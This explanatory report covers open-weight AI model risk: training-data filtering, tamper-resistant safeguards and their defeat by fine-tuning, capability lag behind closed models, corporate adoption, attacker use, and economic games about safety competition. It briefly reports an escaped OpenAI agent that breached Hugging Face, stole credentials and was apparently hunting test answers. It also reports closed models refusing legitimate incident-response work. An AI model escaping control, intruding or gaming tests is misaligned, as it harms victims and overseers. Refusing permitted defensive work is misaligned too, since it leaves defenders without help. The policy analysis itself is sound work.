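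Özcan and colleagues object to the standard OpenAI used. If a developer may publish any model that is not much more dangerous than existing ones, each release raises the level of danger allowed in the next. Ten releases could each pass by adding only a little danger, yet add a lot together. OpenAI had outside experts review its method, but none of them could have stopped the release.

Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared, which supports OpenAI's assumption about refusals. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. In July 2026, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model from December 2025, so OpenAI's finding about gpt-oss is no longer a good guide to the risk from the best open-weight models.

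### Filtering the training data

If a model has never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous, a user who removes its refusals gains much less. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a study from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. They flagged training documents containing terms that experts associate with biological threats, then used a small classifier model to select which of those to discard. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining text.

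The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The filtered models contained far less knowledge about biological threats than an unfiltered one, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore this knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models given existing protections after training.

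Such resistance is limited, because anyone with enough suitable text and computing power can teach a model what its developer left out. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, so a user who has the right documents, or a search tool that finds them, can get around part of the protection. These models had only 6.9 billion parameters, under a hundredth of the size of Muse Spark Open, and a larger model may be able to work out more of the missing material from the general biology it has kept.

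Results also depend on the filter. In 2025, when Anthropic researchers filtered information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the model lost only about a third of its advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge. Stricter filtering would reduce that advantage further, but would also start to discard ordinary science that students and doctors need.

Hacking knowledge is harder to filter because it overlaps so much with legitimate work. A programmer who repairs a memory error has to understand how it happens, and that understanding is much of what an attacker needs. Some AI developers also want their models to be good at hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks specifically to make it better at finding flaws. Filtering out hacking knowledge would have undermined one of the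 model's selling points.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers try to make a finished model hard to retrain. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) first suppressed a model's dangerous knowledge. They then simulated an attack by fine-tuning a copy to restore that knowledge, and adjusted the original so that the same attack would be less effective. They repeated this many times with different attacks, and mixed in ordinary training to keep the model useful.

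On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method blocked most of the fine-tuning attacks that the researchers tried, including some that ran for thousands of steps. But protecting the model against biological misuse lowered its score on a broad test of general knowledge from about 67% to about 55%. A business would notice that loss and could choose an unprotected model instead.

The protection was also fragile. Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that small changes to the attacks could defeat it. An attacker needs to find only one way of retraining the model that the defender didn't prepare for. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that the model loses some ability and that the protection is weak, but they think it is far too early to dismiss such techniques and want developers to invest more in them.

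### Modular training

With filtering, a developer must decide before training whether a model will have dangerous knowledge. Modular training would let the developer include that knowledge and remove it before publishing the model. Anthropic's July statement on open weights cited joint research with AE Studio, a technology company that works on AI alignment, as a possible way to make open-weight models safer, but gave no results.

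An earlier paper with Anthropic researchers among its authors, *Beyond Data Filtering* by Shilov and colleagues (2025), shows how an approach of this kind can work:

1. The developer reserves some of the model's parameters for a dangerous subject.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as dangerous, only the reserved parameters change.
3. When it trains on text labelled as safe, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
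4. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which deletes most of what they held.

The method is meant to cope with labelling mistakes. If a filter misses a dangerous document, its contents spread through the whole model. With this method, once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, they tend to absorb similar material even if it is unlabelled.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When the labels identifying biology text were imperfect, their method removed biology with less loss of knowledge in other subjects than filtering did. Restoring the biology knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a standard method for making a trained model unlearn a subject. The model learned other subjects somewhat less efficiently than one trained normally.

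A model that small cannot help anyone build a weapon, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a model thousands of times larger. Like filtering, the method is also weak when the user supplies the missing information. It could appeal to companies because one training run could produce two products, which would make caution less expensive. A developer could keep the full model behind an API for vetted laboratories and publish the reduced one.

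### Which legal duties a developer can meet

An open-weight developer can meet any duty that it can complete before publication. It can test the model, including a version without refusals, for dangerous abilities and let outside testers repeat the tests. It can also document the results and keep the weights secure until release. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models, because monitoring open-weight models is so difficult.

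The developer can also obey an order to withhold a model, if the order comes before the weights are published. It can delay the release, as Z.ai did, or publish a weaker model and keep the strongest one closed, as Meta does. A law that required developers to keep the risk of misuse low would push them towards these choices, since refusal training alone could not satisfy it. They would have to show that the model lacked the dangerous ability or that an attacker would find it very hard to restore.

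After publication, the developer can still monitor and ban customers of its own API, but it cannot do the same to people who run downloaded copies, and it cannot recall those copies. If it later discovers a serious danger, it can do little more about them than warn people and publish a repaired version, which it cannot make anyone install.

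## Do users switch to open-weight models, and is it because of safeguards?

Companies mostly adopt open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough for the job. Few have publicly named refusals as a reason. The best-documented exception is Hugging Face, whose security staff used a Chinese open-weight model in July 2026 after closed models blocked their work on a cyberattack. The evidence for the fourth premise of the escape argument, that users switch because of the safeguards on closed models, is therefore weak for ordinary businesses and stronger for security work. Attackers have the strongest motive to avoid safeguards, but they also keep finding ways to use closed models.

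### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking. For each new open model, AISI looked for a closed model that had performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

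The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as attacking websites and breaking encryption. The easiest require a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest usually require a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

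The upper figure comes from a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the full 32-step attack. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks, and they have no active defenders.

AISI did not tune the open models for maximum performance, so it may have slightly overstated the lag. It also warned that the estimate could not be used to predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose hacking skills had risen sharply in April.

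GLM-5.3, released in August, was an early test of that. CAISI placed it about four months behind the best American models, which would put it near the April models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight models*. If Epoch AI counted from the August release, GLM-5.3 had reached only the level of closed models from before the jump.

Estimates of general ability vary at least as much. Epoch AI and CAISI each have their own, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates another from an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

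| Estimate | Published | Open models | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open models as a group | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
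| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| yaroslavvb, from Artificial Analysis scores | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score more than its usefulness for new tasks. Businesses and attackers need models for new tasks, so the private tests are probably the better guide to how useful a model would be to them.

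A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching the closed GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. Epoch AI found that the average lag it measured, four months, was about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025, whereas AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed.

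### What the lower price buys

AISI also compared the models' cost per task, at their developers' advertised prices, on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

Prices per token can mislead buyers because models need different numbers of tokens for the same task. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 on either Opus model, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on V4-Pro. GLM-5.2's price advantage over Opus 4.6 was larger per task than per token, which suggests that it needed fewer tokens. V4-Pro apparently needed more tokens than Opus 4.5 but was still far cheaper.

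These were hacking tasks, and the comparison counts only those that both models always solved, so it leaves out the harder work that a customer might pay more for. Ergo scored 20 points lower than Opus 5.5 on Amazon's own engineering tasks, which roughly indicates how much ability a buyer may give up.

Suppose a closed model costs $15 per task and succeeds 85% of the time, while an open one costs $6 and succeeds 65% of the time. Over 100 tasks, the closed model costs $900 more and fails 20 fewer times, so it is worth the money if each failure costs the company more than $45. When a model can't answer a guest's question about a booking, a human agent can take over for a few dollars, but a mistake in payment software could cost thousands. The same company could therefore sensibly use an open model for customer service and a closed one for code.

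Prices also change quickly. In August, Liu (2026) reported in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that OpenAI was cutting the price of one model by 80% and another by 20%.

### Spending, traffic and downloads

Closed models dominate American business when measured by spending. The widely repeated claim that three providers hold 88% of enterprise API use comes from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report for Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. In November 2025, they surveyed 495 AI decision-makers at American companies and asked what share of the company's AI work each model handled. They then weighted the answers by the scale of each company's AI applications and checked the results against published financial figures.

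They estimated that Anthropic had 40% of the market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Open models had 11%, down from 19% a year earlier, and Chinese open models had 1%. They partly blamed the fall on Meta, which had released no major Llama model since April.

The 88% is an estimate of spending, although people often quote it as a measure of use. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers pays for computing but has no API bill for the model. Menlo's totals for AI spending also leave out what companies pay hosts to run models for them, so the report may understate the use of open models. The estimate is also more than a year old and predates GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Ergo.

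Another investor's survey, Andreessen Horowitz's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, puts OpenAI at about 56% of enterprise spending, twice Menlo's estimate. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, so in both surveys the leading company is one the investor had backed. Closed models lead in both surveys. The Decoder reported that more than a third of the companies in the Andreessen Horowitz survey preferred closed models, that the preference was growing, and that technology chiefs cited how quickly those models improve.

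Most companies had not switched providers. In a mid-2025 Menlo survey, covered in National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*, only 11% of teams had switched in the past year. Another 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, and 23% had changed nothing.

Open models look much more popular when usage is measured in tokens rather than dollars, because each dollar buys far more of their tokens. Pritchard (2026), in *Chinese AI Models*, an article on a small technology site, reports that Chinese models handle 46% of the tokens that American companies use, at prices 36 to 55 times lower. The 46% is doubtful and far out of line with the surveys. Even if it were right, Chinese models would receive only about 2% of the money if they charged one thirty-sixth of the price.

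Startups and independent developers appear to use open models more than large companies do. Tully and colleagues reported that use of Qwen, Kimi, GLM and other Chinese models was rising quickly on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

Open models look most popular when measured by downloads. Alibaba's Qwen models had nearly one billion downloads by August 2026, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face. But a download can be a student's experiment, a server fetching the same file again, or a single copy that goes on to serve millions of customers. Closed models aren't downloaded, so these numbers cannot show how many people switched from a closed model to an open one.

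### What House investigators found

The House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) investigated American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models from April to November 2026. The committees' Republican chairs published the results on 20 November under the title *Beijing's AI Playbook*. They used three companies as examples, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the details:

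- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. An AI assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.
- DoorDash had put 25 families of Chinese models into "non-trivial" use, by which it meant spending at least $5,000 on computing and serving. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers.

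Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer anything, so a measure based on developers' revenue would miss this use. The chairs also found that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the main open-model library. That figure covers only open-model downloads, so it does not show how many users left closed models.

The examples show that well-known companies use Chinese models for real work, but not that they depend on them heavily. DoorDash's definition of non-trivial use is so broad that 25 model families could represent as little as $125,000 of computing. The chairs compare Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress set aside $5 billion to remove. DoorDash told them it could take up to six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but it could move most other uses almost immediately. The comparison fits Composer 2 better, because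 its users could not have planned to replace a Chinese model they didn't know they were using.

### Why companies choose open models

The chairs concluded that cost, customisation and performance close to the best models were driving adoption. In the ranking they consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. A company that wanted open weights for any reason would therefore often end up with a Chinese model.

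Cost is the reason given most often for switching. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap" and that Anysphere advertised Composer 2 as matching the leading American systems for less money. The cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery also blamed cost, telling Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies pursuing lower upfront costs would "as always, ignore security and safety issues". He meant that these buyers don't care enough about safety, which is different from wanting a model with fewer safeguards.

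Airbnb and Anysphere also changed the models they downloaded. Anysphere wanted to sell its own model, which is much easier to build from published weights.

Privacy and control matter even to a company whose requests a closed model would never refuse. An open model also gives the company a copy that the developer can't change or withdraw.

Airbnb still uses closed models. Qwen is one of 13 models it uses, according to the Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies*. Companies can send each task to whichever model suits it, so they often add open models without dropping closed ones.

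All of these reasons would remain if closed models refused less. An Airbnb customer's question about a late checkout is unlikely to set off a filter for dangerous requests, so looser filters would give the company little reason to drop Qwen. Safeguards could still have some indirect effect by raising the price of closed models, but they would have to account for most of that price to explain differences as large as those AISI found.

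The surveys offer little evidence that companies want weaker safeguards. In Menlo's 2024 survey, which Willison (2024) quotes, 46% of companies gave security and safety as a reason for moving to a new model, just ahead of price at 44% and performance at 42%. Most of those companies presumably wanted more security and safety. But the survey covered all switches between models, including from one closed model to another, and "security" may have meant protecting company data.

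No published survey seems to have asked companies whether refusals made them switch. The House investigators were mainly interested in China, so companies had little reason to bring up refusals, and a company might not want to tell Congress that it had looked for a less restricted model. A service such as OpenRouter could study this by counting how often a customer sends a request to an open model just after a closed one has refused it. Refusals could be causing some companies to switch in ways nobody has measured, particularly in fields such as security and biology where legitimate requests look dangerous.

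### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 in July 2026 because closed models refused its requests. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring detected an intruder that had taken passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems. The intruder, later identified as OpenAI's escaped agent, had left a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff wanted to use AI models to analyze the log and find out what the intruder had reached.

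The staff first sent the material to closed models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

Hugging Face called keeping the stolen credentials on its own systems a "second benefit", and the order of events supports that account. If privacy had been the main concern, staff would not have started by sending the log to outside companies. Cost doesn't seem to have been a factor.

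*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a newsletter article, names the closed models that blocked the work as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable. An open model helped investigate the attacking models, which also came from a closed developer. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that the attacking models were looking for the answers to a test.

Hugging Face has an interest in the story because its business depends on people sharing open models. But its account is specific, and it wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was giving feedback to the providers.

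The case resembles that of the hospital's security team, which would support the fourth premise most clearly. But it involved only one task during an emergency, and Hugging Face did not say that it had stopped using closed models for other work. It also doesn't show a legal mandate driving a user away. The American state laws don't prescribe filters, so the providers had probably chosen these themselves. A law that did require such filters could cause the same problem at every closed service, leaving defenders with only open models to use.

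The advice Hugging Face drew from the episode could have a more lasting effect. The company told other organisations to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves. Security teams that follow this advice will adopt open models partly because they expect closed ones to refuse.

A second example is much weaker because it is one user's account. The user, a developer, said that Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused. David Sacks repeated the claim and argued that there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do anyway (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The claim is plausible, since GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's exploit-building tasks.

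### What attackers use

We can learn almost nothing about attackers from market shares. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

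The hacking software directs an AI model through an attack. Security teams originally used such programs to test their own defences. Artex, the one attracting the most attention, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

An attacker who uses an open model escapes all of the closed developers' safeguards, while one who buys access to a closed model through a reseller escapes only some. The reseller hides the real customer, so the developer can't easily link suspicious requests to a person, and banning the account may only send the attacker to another reseller. But the requests still pass through the developer's filters, and the model can still refuse them. The NCSC's quoted remarks don't include how many attackers use each route, so they can't show how much of the rise depends on open weights.

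The resale market suggests that attackers still find closed models worth some extra effort. It also suggests that account checks keep at least some attackers from signing up directly, though they might use resellers only because they are cheaper. Some attackers would probably move to resellers if open models disappeared, and some would move to open models if developers shut down the resellers, perhaps accepting a model that was several months behind.

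Attackers have also used closed models for large operations. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes a spying campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in late 2025, that used Claude to break complex attacks into parts and automate 80–90% of the work. Safeguards did not prevent the campaign, but Anthropic could investigate it because it ran the service, which the developer of a downloaded model does not.

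Citing public reports, the House chairs write that someone used a Chinese open-source hacking tool and an open DeepSeek model to breach several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. The case shows that an open model can be used in a serious attack, but not that the attacker had tried a closed model first or would have failed with one.

Price could explain the choice of an open-weight model as well as safeguards do. At the prices AISI used, running its 100-million-token attack once against each of 1,000 networks would cost about $85,000 with Opus 4.5 and $1,190 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro doesn't get as far into a network, but an attacker looking for the worst-defended organisations among 1,000 can accept many failures.

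For now, attackers seem to be gaining speed and scale more than new abilities. The NCSC found that they were exploiting only familiar weaknesses, that their automated attacks were easy to detect, and that standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. It warned that future tools might be stealthier. AISI describes the capability lag of open-weight models as time for defenders to find and fix flaws with the best closed models, before attackers get similar capabilities without the safeguards. It estimates that defenders have four to seven months, but those whose closed model refuses to read attack code will lose some of that time.

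## Do closed developers lower their safeguards to compete?

No closed developer appears to have publicly removed a particular safeguard because of an open-weight rival. OpenAI has reserved the right to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but it does not seem to have announced doing so. Anthropic gave up an important safety commitment in February 2026 and cited competition in general. Most other changes in 2026 made safeguards stricter, usually after a security incident or a jump in a model's hacking skills. The fifth premise of the escape argument, that closed developers respond to open-weight competition by cutting safeguards, is plausible but has little direct evidence.

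Economists study such pressures with games, which are simplified mathematical models of how companies act when each wants the highest payoff and knows what the others want. Four recent papers cover parts of the problem, but none includes a closed developer that chooses its level of safeguards while competing with an open-weight rival for customers. They therefore suggest where the pressure might come from, but not how strong it is.

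### When a weak rule lowers safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a game between a developer, which builds a general-purpose AI model, and an adapter, which turns it into a product for a particular field such as medicine. It has four steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the adapter or both.
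2. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The developer chooses how much safety to build in.
4. The adapter chooses how much to add.

A safer product earns more, but each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. In the simplest version, if the companies split the revenue equally, each one's payoff is half the product's final safety level minus the square of its own contribution. Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over the split. Holding it at half each makes the effect of their rules easy to calculate:

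| Rule | Developer adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Adapter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Adapter must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and adapter 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The rule in the second row makes the product slightly less safe than no rule at all. The adapter has to reach 0.49 whatever the developer does, so the developer leaves all the work to the adapter. The adapter still takes part because it makes a tiny profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that in games of this type, there is always some weak rule on the adapter alone that makes the product less safe, as long as both companies get part of the revenue. In a larger example with three adapters, such a rule lowered the safety of two of the three products.

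The rules in the last row double the product's safety and leave both companies better off. The companies could not have reached this result by promising each other to contribute 0.5, because once the developer had done so, the adapter would earn more by contributing only 0.25. That would leave the developer with a payoff of 0.125, less than it gets without an agreement. The developer can foresee this, so it would not contribute 0.5 in the first place. A law makes the promise credible, which gives companies a reason to ask for regulation. Constantin reported that OpenAI asked California in August to toughen SB 53, which fits this pattern. But OpenAI asked after its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, when it also needed to repair its reputation.

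The main safety laws for the most capable models, in the EU and the three American states, put duties on the original developer, so they don't fit the backfiring case. The EU's treatment of smaller models fits better. A developer below the compute threshold has no duty to test for safety, while a company that builds a high-risk product on its model will have several from December 2027. The developer could then leave the safety work to that company, whether the developer's model was open or closed.

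In this game, a developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing from the products built on them would contribute no safety, with or without a rule. Real open-weight developers do contribute some, as Z.ai did when it held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, so revenue from products cannot be their only motive.

### Competition that raises safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no backfiring. It analyzes a game in which one AI provider serves several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use its model to answer customers. The provider invests in safety, the agencies negotiate their fees with it, each agency adds its own safety training, and then they compete for customers. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost. An agency's cost per sale is a + b/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety training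 data, a is the part of the cost that more data doesn't reduce, b is how much accidents cost when there is little data, and β is how quickly that accident cost falls as data is added.

A minimum safety level for the agencies either changes nothing, because they already exceed it, or raises total investment. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier result to a fuller treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of moves probably matters too. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fees after investing in safety, so investing less leaves it with a less valuable product to sell. In the game by Laufer and colleagues, the developer secures its share before it invests.

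Competition makes the agencies invest more in safety than would be best for their joint profits. Suppose three agencies offer close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1). Tsoy's formulas imply that when one agency cuts its accident costs, it gains about 2.3 times as much as the industry does, because it also takes sales from its rivals. All three have this incentive, so they all spend more than they would if they could agree to spend less.

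Stronger competition can still reduce total investment, since it leaves each agency with less profit to protect. The provider may also invest too little, because its safety work helps every agency but it recovers only part of the benefit through fees. Very strict rules could drive the provider out of the market.

These results don't carry over easily to the safeguards in the escape argument. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that gives better advice because bad advice hurts its business. A filter that stops a customer from writing ransomware protects other people, so the customer has no reason to pay extra for it. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and leaves open-weight rivals for later work. The game gives good reason to expect competition to make AI products more reliable, but not harder to misuse.

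### A newcomer with a looser standard

Safeguards can also lower a model's quality. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) analyzes competition between an established company and a newcomer. The established company must meet a stricter safety standard because the public and regulators watch it more closely. Each company trains a simple statistical model and chooses what share of its training examples to label with the safest answer instead of the most useful one. Because the two answers differ, making the model safer reduces its performance.

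The newcomer can win with limited data even if the established company has unlimited data. More data lets the established company learn its compromise between usefulness and safety more precisely, but doesn't remove the compromise.

When the established company's data is also limited, the newcomer needs less data relative to its rival as the rival's data grows. With settings taken from research on language models, the newcomer at first has to match each increase in its rival's data. Later, when the rival's data grows tenfold, the newcomer needs only about 5.6 times as much as before, and eventually further increases don't raise the amount it needs.

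The newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly if the standards move closer together. With the same settings and an established company that has unlimited data, halving the difference between the standards means the newcomer needs nearly 8 times as much data, or about 15 times as much if the difference was smaller to begin with. A law that held both companies to similar standards would protect safer companies but make the market harder to enter.

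Developers of open-weight models could benefit from a looser standard in this way, but their models have not yet overtaken the best closed models in general ability. The developers may still have too little data and computing power, or safety training may reduce performance less than it does in the game. The game also fits refusal training, which changes the model itself, better than it fits a filter on a closed service, which blocks certain requests without making the answers to others worse.

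Jagadeesan and colleagues hold the established company's standard fixed, so their result explains why that company might want to lower it but doesn't show whether it would. A company that cut its safeguards to win back customers could suffer the damage to its reputation that it kept its standard high to avoid.

### Opening a model to avoid a cost

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies how a developer might escape a legal burden by opening its model. A regulator first decides how open a model must be to qualify for an exemption, and sets a cost for developers that don't qualify. The developer and a specialist company then bargain over how to share revenue. Finally, the developer chooses how open to make its model, and the specialist pays to improve it.

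Openness, ω, runs from 0, where the developer does not release the model, to 1, where it publishes everything without restrictions. A model available only through a tightly controlled API is close to 0. The developer's payoff is:

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

Here α₀ is the model's performance before the specialist works on it, and α₁ is its performance afterwards. The developer's gain in reputation from openness is ε, its share of the revenue is δ, and the cost of running the model is c. The term α₀ω is the cost of documenting and releasing the model. The developer pays p only if ω is below the regulator's threshold.

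Suppose the base performance is 1, the reputation gain is 0.7, the revenue share stays at 0.5, the running cost is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.8. If the developer keeps the model nearly closed, the specialist can do almost nothing with it, so performance stays at about 1. The developer gets 0.5 in revenue and spends 0.1 on running the model, which leaves 0.40 − p.

If the developer opens the model just enough to qualify, the specialist raises its performance to about 1.33. Reputation and revenue together bring the developer about 0.88, but releasing the model costs 0.80 and running its part of the service costs about 0.03, which leaves about 0.05. The developer will therefore open the model only if p exceeds about 0.35, nearly 90% of what it could earn by staying closed.

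The same calculation for weaker and stronger models gives very different answers:

| Base performance | Payoff if nearly closed | Best payoff if open enough to qualify | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 − p | 0.165, fully open | Opens if p exceeds 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.40 − p | 0.05, at the threshold | Opens if p exceeds 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.80 − p | −0.11, at the threshold | Never opens, and withholds the model if p exceeds 0.80 |

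Stronger models tend to stay closed because the developer has more revenue to lose. In this example, each added unit of base performance is worth 0.40 to a developer that stays nearly closed, but loses 0.16 for a developer at the threshold, because the cost of release rises faster than the gains. The specialist also improves every model by the same amount, so the improvement matters less to a developer whose model is already good.

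The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the reputation gain were 1, its maximum, the developer of the strongest model would also open it once p exceeded 0.35. This case may better describe a Chinese lab that wants to become known abroad but has trouble selling API access to cautious foreign businesses.

Real laws seldom impose a p large enough to affect how developers release their strongest models. Neither the EU nor the American states exempt open versions of such models from their safety rules, so releasing one openly doesn't avoid those rules. The federal review burdens only closed models, but it is limited to state-of-the-art ones, whose developers earn the most by keeping them closed. Qiu and colleagues leave out both the safety risks of openness and competition between developers, so their game covers whether a developer releases a model openly, not how good its safeguards are.

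### What safety frameworks allow if rivals are careless

Some companies have written the fear of careless rivals into their own rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong safeguards against misuse before the company releases a model that reaches its "High" level of danger in hacking or in biology and chemistry. One clause covers the possibility that another developer releases a system that dangerous without comparable protections. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in the same area. It can do so only if it:

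- judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it would do little if the rival published its weights. A downloaded copy may have no working safeguards, so almost any filter on OpenAI's service would be more protective. OpenAI could also confirm the danger of an open-weight model more easily than that of a closed one, since it could download the model and test it.

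The condition on overall risk would restrain OpenAI more. Its best models are usually some months ahead of the open ones, so weakening their safeguards would give attackers abilities they could not already download. OpenAI could more easily defend relaxing its rules for help that an open model already provides, but it would then be relying on the kind of comparison with existing models that Özcan and colleagues criticised when OpenAI released gpt-oss.

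GLM-5.3 is the most obvious candidate to trigger the clause. OpenAI's "High" level for hacking includes models that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit important flaws. GLM-5.3's partial successes in exploit and attack tests may not qualify it for that level.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced using the clause in response to Z.ai or anyone else, which suggests it hasn't done so, since it promised to acknowledge such a change. But rivals could also affect its safeguards without any formal adjustment. When OpenAI's safety advisers decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough, they consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what protections other developers have used. A careless rival could therefore make them more willing to accept a particular set of safeguards. The framework doesn't require OpenAI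 to announce how much a rival influenced such a decision.

OpenAI could also reduce its safeguards without breaking the law. In May 2026, when it published a separate framework for complying with Californian and European rules, OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework included practices beyond current legal requirements. It began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, and it is not clear whether the new version will keep the clause.

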